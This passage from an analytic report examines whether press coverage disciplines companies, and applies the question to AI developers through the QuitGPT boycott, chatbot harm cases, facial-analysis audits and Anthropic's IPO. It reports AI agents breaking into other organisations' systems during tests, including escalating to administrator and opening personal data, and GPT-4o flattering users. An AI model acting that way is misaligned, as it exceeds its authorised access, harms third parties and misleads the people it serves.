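When newspapers wrote about a consumer-goods producer's emissions, the company cut them by 29 percent relative to plants without coverage. Emissions at the two groups of plants had shown no sign of different trends beforehand. The cuts were a response to coverage rather than deterrence, but they give other managers a reason to take the threat of coverage seriously.

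The result is hard to reconcile with the evidence that shoppers react little to bad news and soon return. Managers may overestimate how many customers they will lose, since they cannot see how shoppers would have reacted to a story that never ran. Or the cuts may have been inexpensive enough that even a small risk to sales justified them. In either case, coverage would prevent more pollution than would be expected from its effect on sales, but only while managers keep overestimating their losses or the cuts remain inexpensive.

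### Investors and published emissions data

Some of the earliest evidence on publicity and pollution comes from the same inventory. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) examined the EPA's release of the data in June 1989. Journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported higher pollution, and the shares of companies in the inventory fell when the figures came out.

Konar and Cohen found in *Information As Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose shares fell most on the day of publication later reduced their emissions by more than others in the same industry. The loss may have frightened managers into cleaning up. But investors may have marked down the shares because they already expected the company to spend money on cleaner equipment. Companies with unusually high emissions also had more room to reduce them.

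Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that when the EPA expanded the list of chemicals that plants had to report, plants belonging to privately held companies improved faster than those belonging to listed companies. This suggests that pressure from shareholders was not the main reason for the cuts. Smaller plants and those close to their headquarters also improved faster. An owner who lives near a plant may care more about what the neighbours think than a distant chief executive cares about a small fall in the share price.

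Massier and Römer (2012) found that German investors reacted when a European register published companies' emissions. Share prices fell, and pollutants other than carbon dioxide accounted for the fall. Carbon dioxide does not poison people living near a factory, so they have no special reason to sue or request an inspection. Investors may have reacted only to emissions that could lead neighbors to take action that costs the company money.

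### What these settings have in common

Most of these studies concern conduct that a regulator can punish. OSHA can issue another fine, and FINRA can bar an adviser from the industry. The violations are also easy to count, because an agency records them or a plant has to report its emissions. Many readers of the coverage are at risk themselves, as workers at a similar plant, clients of a local adviser or residents who breathe the same air.

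The cost condition shows how much a newspaper's effect can depend on a regulator and a strong audience. Suppose a newspaper raises d, the chance of discovery, from 0.2 to 0.3, and c, the chance that the audience hears, from 0.25 to 0.75. The table gives the expected cost of misconduct with and without the newspaper.

| | Without the newspaper | With the newspaper | Added deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
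| $100 million fine, audience can impose $200 million | $30 million | $75 million | $45 million |
| No fine, audience can impose $200 million | $10 million | $45 million | $35 million |
| $100 million fine, audience can impose $20 million | $21 million | $34.5 million | $13.5 million |
| No fine, audience can impose $20 million | $1 million | $4.5 million | $3.5 million |

In this example, a powerful audience matters more than the fine, partly because it can impose a penalty twice as large. The newspaper also makes the audience more likely to hear about misconduct once it is discovered, while the fine depends only on discovery. In practice, audiences and regulators rarely act independently. Workers can call in an inspector, and a client can use a regulator's findings against an adviser. Without a regulator, an audience may also lose some of its power.

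A company that breaks a public promise but no law is often in the second row. There may be no agency that can fine it, so deterrence depends on customers, investors or employees who care about the promise and can act on it. When the harm is to distant people who neither buy from the company nor work for it, the company is closer to the last row, and even intense coverage adds little deterrence.

AI developers also differ from the companies in these studies because their users are spread across many countries, so no local newspaper reaches everyone at risk. Developers' employees are easier to reach and harder to replace, which makes them the nearest equivalent to the workers in Johnson's study. However, a fault in an AI model does not usually endanger the person who built it.

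Readers also can't easily compare two companies when misconduct has no agreed definition or common count, and a manager who wants to avoid bad press may not know what to change. By contrast, an OSHA press release can report that a plant broke six specific rules and owes $73,275, so a manager at a nearby plant knows which rules to check. Researchers need consistent records too. They could measure deterrence at American factories because violations had been recorded in the same way for years, including at plants that never made the news.

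## AI developers and their customers

Someone who objects to how OpenAI behaves can stop using ChatGPT in a minute, and several competitors offer a similar chatbot for free. Leaving is much easier than changing banks, so the drawbacks of a worse product and of switching (Q and S in the condition for leaving a company) should hold back fewer customers. A boycott in February and March 2026 tested this, although it concerned a contract rather than a safety incident (an event in which an AI system causes harm or does something its operators had not authorised).

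### OpenAI's Pentagon contract

The boycott grew out of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for "all lawful purposes" and threatened to end the company's contract, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026). Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its technology, and hours later Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

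Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's position, so critics accused him of opportunism. He replied that his contract contained the same protections. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, quotes the relevant clauses. The clauses allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics pointed out that this still allowed monitoring with some constraints, and analysis of data that is not legally private because anyone can buy it from a broker.

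The deal's value is unclear. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it at up to $200 million, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) gives that figure for a one-year contract that OpenAI had won in June 2025.

### What a 295 percent rise means

Most news reports repeated a figure from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app usage. The firm's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that on Saturday 28 February, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent from the day before, compared with an average daily change of 9 percent over the previous month.

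A 295 percent rise means almost four times as many people deleted the app as on Friday. Sensor Tower published no count of uninstalls, so the rise could represent few people or many. The table assumes, for illustration, that 50 million Americans had the app.

| Uninstalls on Friday | Uninstalls on Saturday | Extra uninstalls as a share of 50 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 19,750 | 0.03% |
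| 50,000 | 197,500 | 0.3% |
| 250,000 | 987,500 | 1.5% |

The 9 percent average mostly reflects ordinary ups and downs in daily uninstalls, not sustained growth, which at 9 percent a day would multiply uninstalls by 13 in a month. Daily percentage changes average above zero even when uninstalls rise and fall without growing overall. If uninstalls go from 100 to 150 and back to 100, the changes are plus 50 percent and minus 33 percent, which average to about plus 8 percent.

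The average over several days is a better measure. Between 28 February and 3 March, daily uninstalls of ChatGPT averaged three times the level of the previous 30 days. This was more than a one-day spike, though people who delete the app can keep using the website, and deleting it does not cancel a subscription.

Sensor Tower's figures on use show a smaller change. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13 percent on the Saturday and another 5 percent on the Sunday, but were only 2 percent below the previous week's level. Many people use chatbots for work or school, so much of the fall from Friday was probably the usual weekend decline. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3 percent on the Monday.

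### Where the customers went

Claude's American downloads rose by 37 percent on the Friday and 51 percent on the Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Claude also became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports that Claude overtook ChatGPT in total American downloads on 2 March according to Sensor Tower, and two days earlier according to Appfigures, another tracker.

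Claude could grow this fast because its audience was small. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger, so Claude's would have grown by 60 percent if only 1 percent of ChatGPT's users had moved to it.

Some of these users would have come anyway. Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl in February, and it had been in the top ten since. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the competing data firm Apptopia, attributes most of Claude's success to a better product and campaigns to get people to install it, though it also reports that downloads accelerated as the dispute with the Pentagon became public.

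ChatGPT's decline had also started before the contract. Its share of daily users among the seven largest chatbot apps in the United States fell from 57 percent in August 2025 to 42 percent in February 2026, according to Apptopia, and its number of American daily users had fallen for four months in a row. Google's Gemini gained the most. Comparing ChatGPT's use before and after the contract would therefore overstate the boycott's effect.

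### How many people took part

QuitGPT, the campaign behind the boycott, began before the contract. Activists started it after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political group supporting Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. At that point the organisers claimed about 17,000 pledges. In an early copy of the QuitGPT website, they promised to stop the boycott once OpenAI's executives ended their donations to Trump and the Republicans.

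After the contract, the organisers' count rose to 1.5 million and then to 2.5 million within about a week. According to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), it included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott on social media. Someone who shared a post and kept using ChatGPT would therefore count. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* notes that the campaign also claimed 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions, but that figure had earlier been its total for every kind of action. Nobody outside the campaign has confirmed either number.

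Even if the organisers' figures are right, all 2.5 million participants would be only about 0.28 percent of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. But if 1.5 million people did cancel, that would be about 3 percent of its roughly 50 million subscribers, a loss that a company would notice.

Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, imagined a more drastic boycott by 10 million users. If 5 percent of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month. Over a full year, that would be 0.4 percent of its annual revenue target of about $30 billion. The loss could be several times larger if people who care enough to boycott are also more likely to pay.

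### The amended contract

On Monday 2 March, three days after the announcement, OpenAI published additional terms. Under these terms, the Pentagon will not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, explicitly including the use of personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its services without a new agreement. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman had approached the Pentagon to rework the contract, and the two sides had not yet formally signed the changes the next day. He told employees that the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

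The backlash probably caused the amendment, given the short interval and Altman's own explanation, but it is less clear whose reaction mattered. OpenAI employees had also publicly questioned the deal, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*, and Altman first wrote his message about the new clauses for staff. OpenAI had yielded to its employees before, when it released former staff from their exit agreements in 2024.

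The amendment was substantive because it closed the gap on commercial data. But OpenAI kept the contract, and the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave unclear what happens when the military collects Americans' data while looking for something else. Outsiders cannot easily check compliance because the work is classified. OpenAI says it can do so through its own software and staff with security clearances, which makes it responsible for policing a contract that it earns money from.

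The boycott also had advantages that a campaign over a safety incident would often lack. Customers knew of a competitor that had just refused the terms they objected to, and they all heard the news in the same weekend. After the agent incidents of 2026, which involved both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, worried customers had a less obvious alternative. In September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a boycott on safety grounds in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), but he asked people to give up the whole technology. For someone who relies on a chatbot at work, that is a much greater sacrifice than switching to another one.

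### User numbers as a test of customer reaction

By late September, OpenAI was telling developers that they could reach "our collective 1.2B weekly users" (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). "Collective" could mean that the figure includes the company's other products. *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网), reports that ChatGPT alone had passed 1.2 billion, while ChatGPT Work and the programming tool Codex had more than 35 million. Even if the 1.2 billion included those 35 million, ChatGPT would still have about 1.16 billion.

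The boycott did not stop ChatGPT from growing. Its weekly users rose from 900 million in February to 1.2 billion in September, or by about 1.4 million a day. At that rate, it would have replaced all 2.5 million claimed participants in less than two days.

It may still have slowed growth, since nobody knows how many users ChatGPT would have had without it. Growth did slow that spring. Sensor Tower estimated that monthly users were up 168 percent in January but only 78 percent in April, apparently compared with a year earlier, according to The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing*. The slowdown may have had other causes, since very large products usually grow more slowly as they run out of new people to reach, and Gemini was gaining users throughout.

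Uninstalls were 413 percent higher in March than a year before and 132 percent higher in April. A product with more users also has more people deleting it, so these figures need adjusting for user growth. In April, uninstalls were 2.32 times the previous year's level and monthly users 1.78 times, so uninstalls per user were about 30 percent higher. If user growth in March was between the January and April rates, uninstalls per user that month were roughly two to three times the previous year's level. The reaction was therefore large in March and had mostly faded a month later, a duration somewhat similar to the four to six weeks that researchers found for supermarkets and shops.

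A worldwide total is also a poor measure of an American boycott. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by another 1.7 percent in June, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). In the same report, 86 percent of American users regularly used only one chatbot app in the second quarter. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 percent less time per day in ChatGPT over the next 30 days, which means many of them added a second chatbot without giving up the first. A count of weekly users does not measure that drop in time spent.

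### When the product harms people

In other cases, the press reported that a chatbot had harmed its users, or people in pictures that users asked it to alter. The table lists five of these cases, including the one about Meta's chatbot rules from the beginning of this report.

| Product | Coverage | Main changes | Courts and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Excessive flattery, late April 2025 | Withdrew the update from 28 April 2025 | No known part |
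| ChatGPT for teenagers | Suicide of a 16-year-old, 26 August 2025 | Parental controls, announced on 2 September and launched on 29 September 2025 | Parents' lawsuit; federal inquiry from 11 September |
| Character.AI | Suicide of a 14-year-old, October 2024 | Ended open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025 | Several lawsuits, the federal inquiry and a proposed federal ban |
| Meta's chatbots | Rules on romantic chats with children, 14 August 2025 | Deleted passages and limited teenagers' access in August 2025; closed AI characters to them in early 2026 | Pressure from senators; the federal inquiry |
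| Grok (xAI) | Sexualised images of real people, early January 2026 | Restricted image tools on 9 and 14 January 2026 | Orders from India and the European Commission; two national blocks; investigations in Britain and California |

GPT-4o is the only case in which customer complaints alone seem to have been enough to change a developer's behavior. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the model, then ChatGPT's default, and users began posting examples of it praising obviously bad ideas. News sites reported the complaints, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. The coverage probably added little, because users could see the problem themselves. Restoring the previous version also cost OpenAI almost nothing.

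Customers, however, are unreliable judges of whether a chatbot is too flattering. OpenAI later said it had released the update because users in trials liked it, even though some of its expert testers had felt it was slightly off. When the company replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model in August 2025, so many subscribers protested that it brought the old one back within days. A developer that simply follows its customers' preferences could make its chatbot more flattering.

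The changes for teenagers took longer and involved the law from the start. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, and the New York Times published their story the same day. OpenAI responded that day with a statement about its safeguards and announced parental controls a week later. The lawsuit supplied the chat records that gave the story its detail, so the effects of the lawsuit and the story are almost impossible to separate. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, then ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions.

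Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, gives a better idea of what coverage achieves before officials get involved. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company, and the story received worldwide attention. Character.AI immediately added safety measures, such as a message directing users to a suicide helpline, but still let teenagers chat. It did not announce that it would end open-ended chats for them until a year later. By then a judge had let the mother's case proceed, other families had sued, and two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators.

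Customers of xAI's chatbot Grok used it to harm other people, who often had no account to cancel. Around the new year of 2026, users of X, the social network in the same group as xAI, asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs. On 2 January India's IT ministry ordered X to deal with the obscene images Grok was producing, and on 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok. The next day X limited the tool in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following days, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. On 14 January California's attorney general announced another investigation, and X said the same day that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters testing Grok in the following weeks could still get it to produce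 sexualised images of people who had not consented.

In four of these five cases, the developer made the quickest and cheapest changes before any official had acted or just as a lawsuit was filed. The exception was Grok, where the first restriction came a week after India's order. Developers withdrew a product from a whole group of users only after courts or regulators were involved. Five prominent cases are not enough to show that this pattern holds generally.

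### An earlier test with facial analysis

The 2018 audit *Gender Shades* allows a rare comparison between AI vendors that researchers had publicly criticised and vendors they had not. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii could tell men from women in 1,270 photographs of members of parliament. All three companies' software misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men, and newspapers reported the results widely.

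In August 2018, about six months later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two vendors, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Vendor | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No test | 31.4% |
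| Kairos | No test | 22.5% |

All three vendors named in the first audit had released new versions that made fewer mistakes. The other two, Amazon and Kairos, were still making about as many mistakes as the named vendors had made at first, although they could have read the same articles. The publicity seems to have corrected the named companies without deterring the others. But nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may also have improved, from an even worse starting point. The named companies may also have been better at fixing such problems, or already working on them.

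Buolamwini and Gebru had sent their results to the vendors before publication, so the effect of press coverage is hard to separate from that of the audit. The published error rate gave vendors a specific target and let business customers compare suppliers. The target may also have encouraged vendors to improve on this test without becoming equally accurate elsewhere.

Amazon disputed the second audit and said the researchers had used an outdated version of its software. In June 2020, Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition for a year, and IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. Both companies made these decisions during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Greater accuracy would not have satisfied people who objected to any police use of the technology.

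### Business customers and AI agents

Companies that buy AI models have more to lose than most consumers if a model misbehaves, especially when it acts on its own as an agent. The news site VentureBeat surveys companies on how far they trust agents to change live software without a person checking first. In July 2026, 75 percent of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents either allowed some such changes or planned to within a year. Plumb reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) that the share was 56 percent by August.

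The 56 percent includes the 32 percent that already let agents make certain low-risk changes without review and the 24 percent that were building systems to allow this. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

The August survey had 140 respondents. About 16 percent of them did not use autonomous agents, so the main result comes from roughly 118 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, but neither survey's sample was random, because both relied on VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The two surveys also had different respondents. The August group contained more executives with the final say over purchases (53 percent, up from 44), but this does not explain the decline, because the share fell even further among those executives, from 88 to 61 percent.

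Between the two surveys, newspapers reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems, and this coverage may have made businesses more careful. VentureBeat's data cannot establish the cause, and respondents also had their own reasons for caution. Among organisations that test AI systems before using them, 61 percent said that in the past year at least one system had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. Such a failure is reason enough for a manager to want human review, even without press coverage.

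Restricting an agent is also different from leaving its supplier. Suppose an agent saves a company $1 million a year but causes an expected $400,000 of damage when nobody checks its work. Human review would cost $150,000 and reduce the expected damage to $50,000. A competing agent offers a net benefit of $700,000, but switching would cost $200,000 in the first year.

| What the customer does | Net benefit in the first year |
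|---|---|
| Lets the agent work without review | $600,000 |
| Keeps the agent and adds human review | $800,000 |
| Switches to the competitor | $500,000 |
| Stops using agents | $0 |

The customer's best choice is to add review. The developer may then lose no sales, while the customer pays for the extra supervision. In the cost condition, L stays close to zero even though the customer has heard the news, believed it and acted on it. The developer would lose money only if closer supervision made customers use its agents less or discouraged them from buying more. The August survey suggests that some customers responded by buying more tools, as the share using OpenAI's own software for evaluating AI systems rose from 31 to 59 percent.

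Large customers sometimes leave, but leaving takes time. Even when President Trump ordered the government to stop using Claude, he gave the Pentagon six months to remove it from military systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. Between 2023 and early 2026, OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50 to 27 percent while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent, according to figures Alberto cites. Most of that shift happened before the boycott, and Alberto attributes ChatGPT's long decline in market share to stronger competitors and dissatisfaction with the product.

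## AI developers and their investors

For most of 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed on a stock exchange. When newspapers reported that summer that both companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems, there was no share price to show how investors reacted. Anthropic sold shares to the public only in November, after it had disclosed its incidents. The evidence on investors is therefore indirect, and comes mainly from studies of other companies whose AI failed and from what investors paid for Anthropic shares once they knew about the incidents.

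### Event studies of AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that these failures reduced the companies' value. Failures of accuracy did the most damage, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

This order partly fits the pattern for counterparty harm. A customer who gets wrong answers has paid for a bad service, while unfair treatment often falls on people the company has turned away, such as rejected applicants. But safety and privacy failures hurt customers too, so the pattern cannot explain the whole order.

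Shares in small companies fell further than shares in large ones, which may be because the same loss is a larger fraction of a small company's value. A failure that costs $50 million equals 5 percent of the value of a $1 billion company but only 0.005 percent of the value of a $1 trillion company. More recent failures also did more damage, perhaps because companies now use AI for more important work.

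*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger effect. Shares in five American banks and financial firms fell an average of 21.04 percent more than expected after AI incidents.

With only five companies, one collapse can produce most of the average fall. If four fell by 5 percent and the fifth by 85.2 percent, the average fall would be 21.04 percent. In this invented case the standard error would be 16 points, so the average fall would be only 1.3 times its standard error. With a sample of five, the ratio must be about 2.8 to count as significant, instead of the usual two, because it is hard to estimate from so few companies how much results vary.

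Durongkadej and colleagues also found that the companies with incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow. The incidents may have caused these problems, but a company short of cash may also test its software less carefully. Across the financial industry, shares fell by just 0.13 percent over three days.

Both studies are mainly about companies that use AI. The five companies in one study are banks and financial firms. Song and colleagues aim to measure what adopting AI can cost, although a sample like theirs could include a listed developer such as Google. When a bank's chatbot gives bad advice, the bank has to answer to its customers, who may never learn which developer trained the model. The developer loses nothing if the bank keeps paying for the model.

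### What Anthropic told investors

A company must file a description of its business with the SEC before it first sells shares to the American public in an initial public offering (IPO). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 93 of the filing's 335 pages describe risks.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic warned in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that are becoming harder to monitor. The company also acknowledged that its models' abilities might grow faster than its safety measures.

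Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

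Anthropic told investors that insurance might not cover a disaster and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover one, CBS News reports. It also warned that a serious incident at any developer could damage the entire AI industry. If customers and lawmakers judge developers by one another's conduct, as buyers judged German carmakers after the Volkswagen scandal, Anthropic's shareholders bear part of the risk that OpenAI or xAI takes.

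Readers disagree about how frank this is. Mills calls it unusually candid. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and mentioned existential risk only briefly. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic unilaterally postponed training its next model, which counts against that conclusion, though the delay was only about six weeks.

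An incident could hurt shareholders through the more ordinary risks. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use and can cut back quickly. Its costs are much harder to cut because it has committed to spending about $900.9 billion, nearly all on computing, according to finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026). In the third quarter, it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. If customers had spent 5 percent less and costs had stayed the same, the loss would have been about $1.4 billion.

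### What risk disclosure does legally

The SEC requires companies to describe the main factors that make an investment risky, and long lists are normal in IPO filings, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News. Companies also have a reason to write more than the minimum, because a clear warning makes it harder for investors to win a lawsuit under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. That section lets investors sue if a registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep the statement from misleading them. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

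Warning investors about a risk protects a company less if it hides that the event has already happened. American courts have let investors sue companies that described such risks as hypothetical. If Anthropic had written only that its models could break into other organisations' systems, without mentioning that four of them had done so, it would have exposed itself to such a suit.

The 93 pages are not evidence of restraint, because a reckless developer would have as much reason to list catastrophic risks as a careful one. Both want protection from lawsuits, and listing a risk does not oblige a company to reduce it. The disclosure still has some value to outsiders, since Anthropic is legally liable for what it says there about its incidents in a way that it is not for a blog post.

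Section 11 also limits what investors can recover, because its damages cover only losses below the offer price. Someone who bought at the offer price of $83 and sold at $76 could claim up to $7 a share, but someone who bought at $111.50 and sold at $90 could claim nothing under that section. Anthropic could reduce the $7 by proving that something other than a misleading statement had caused the fall, and both sides would probably hire economists to run event studies.

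A suit against Anthropic over the summer's incidents would face an obstacle, because the company disclosed them before the public could buy its shares. OpenAI's investors bought their stakes privately, so a suit by them would depend on what the company told them at the time. Shareholder suits over AI are becoming more common. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) note in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* that AI accounted for more than 40 percent of the 2025 suits that Stanford Law School's clearinghouse lists under current trends. That category covers only some shareholder suits, and its AI suits include complaints that companies exaggerated what their AI could do.

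### The share price after the listing

Buyers knew about the incidents when Anthropic set its share price. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer. Demand was still strong. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but the offering grew to 980 million at $83 (Financer, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026). The table shows what happened after the offering.

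| Date (2026) | Share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83 | Anthropic sets the offer price |
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 | First day of trading |
| 23 November | Closed at about $87.50 | Other AI shares rise |
| 24 November | Fell to about $76 | First fall below the offer price |
| 27 November | Closed at $91.88 | |
| 30 November | Closed at $106.45 | Anthropic delays its next model |
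| 2 December | Closed at $111.78 | |
| 3 December | Reached $123.18 during the day | Highest price so far |
| 4 December | Rose 4.1 percent | Technology shares fall on news about OpenAI |

Some reports linked the fall in Anthropic's share price on 24 November to an Axios article about employees' fears over unreleased models. The link is plausible, because such fears could lead to delays, resignations or new regulation. But there were other possible causes, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) said the reason was not immediately clear.

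The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* instead points to a wider fall in technology shares, worries about the cost of data centres, and sales by insiders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, had each sold shares worth about $280 million, according to a filing late on 23 November. This was probably not new information, because the final prospectus had already disclosed that the seven co-founders would sell 23.65 million shares in the offering, or about 3.38 million each, which matches the number in the filing. Traders may still have reacted to the headline.

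The banks that managed Anthropic's IPO had also lost a reason to support the share price. In most IPOs, the banks sell more shares than the company has issued. They then cover the difference either by buying shares on the market, which supports a falling price, or by buying them from the company at the offer price. Anthropic's banks had bought them from the company.

The shares may have fallen simply because they were overpriced at first. The fund manager Peter Andersen called the fall "the real price discovery". Facebook's shares fell below their offer price on their second day of trading in 2012, without comparable safety news.

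An event study cannot settle whether the Axios article caused the 13 percent fall. It needs months of earlier returns to estimate how a share usually moves, and Anthropic's shares had closed only three times by 24 November. A 13 percent fall would be unremarkable if they normally move by 10 percent a day, but would need an explanation if they normally move by 4 percent. Minute-by-minute prices would help, because a sudden drop just after Axios published its article would strengthen the case for a link, though the evidence would still come from one company on one day.

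The rise in Anthropic's share price on 30 November shows how easily one day's trading can support the opposite conclusion. That morning Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. The shares had risen 15.9 percent by the close, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That gain was worth roughly $260 billion at the price and valuation The Straits Times had reported six days earlier.

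The rise does not necessarily show that investors reward caution. The announcement came before the market opened, but the shares were up only about 7 percent at the opening, and more than half of the gain came later in the day. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated news alert, lists the delay as bad news for the shares. It attributes the optimism to a higher revenue forecast and to Anthropic's inclusion in a group of share indexes, which forces funds that track them to buy the shares. Nolan adds that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way of defeating encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours and some experts doubted them, but investors who believed them may have wanted the shares more.

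Anthropic's abnormal return on 4 December is hard to estimate because the benchmark was also affected by news about AI. The Nasdaq index fell 2.4 percent, largely because of disappointing news about OpenAI's revenue, while Anthropic rose 4.1 percent, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*. If Anthropic normally moves in step with the index, its abnormal return was 6.5 percent. But without the OpenAI news the index might not have fallen at all, and Anthropic's abnormal return would then have been only about 4 percent. Johannesson and colleagues warn that this problem is especially common with news about AI, because such news affects so many companies at once.

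### Who can act on a fall in value

A lower share price puts pressure on managers only if it harms them or if shareholders can replace them. At Anthropic, public shareholders can do very little. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the company has five classes of shares and sold only one of them to the public. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes what holders of each class can do.

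| Class | Held by | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One vote a share, 49.9 percent of votes in total on most matters |
| F (one share) | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of votes on most matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | No vote except where the law requires one |
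| E | Employees other than founders | Votes on a few issues |

If every other shareholder voted against Anthropic's founders, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. They lose this power only if their number stays below three for 90 days in a row, which starts a 450-day transition. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales's case for engagement depends on shareholders being able to vote on a company's conduct. Anthropic's public shareholders can't win such a vote against the founders, so they can only try to persuade them or sell their shares.

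The founders lose money when the price falls. Dario Amodei had about 245 million shares, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. On 24 November, his shares lost about $2.8 billion in value between the previous close and the low of $76. It is hard to know how much that matters to someone whose stake was still worth more than $18 billion. Employees who are paid partly in shares may care more, and Anthropic needs to keep them.

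The trust could remove directors over misconduct even if the share price was rising. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they would have to respond to the conduct itself rather than to the share price. But thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

OpenAI's investors have more influence when the company needs money, because they can refuse, offer a lower price or ask for conditions. At other times they have less, since OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange and investors cannot easily sell after a bad headline. People who cannot invest in OpenAI directly can trade shares in its backers. Shares in SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, fell by as much as 10 percent on the news that OpenAI had missed a revenue target, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI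 stock selloff*. Researchers could also use SoftBank's shares to study reactions to OpenAI's incidents, but SoftBank owns so much else that a moderate effect would be hard to see.

### Sales and financing after the incidents
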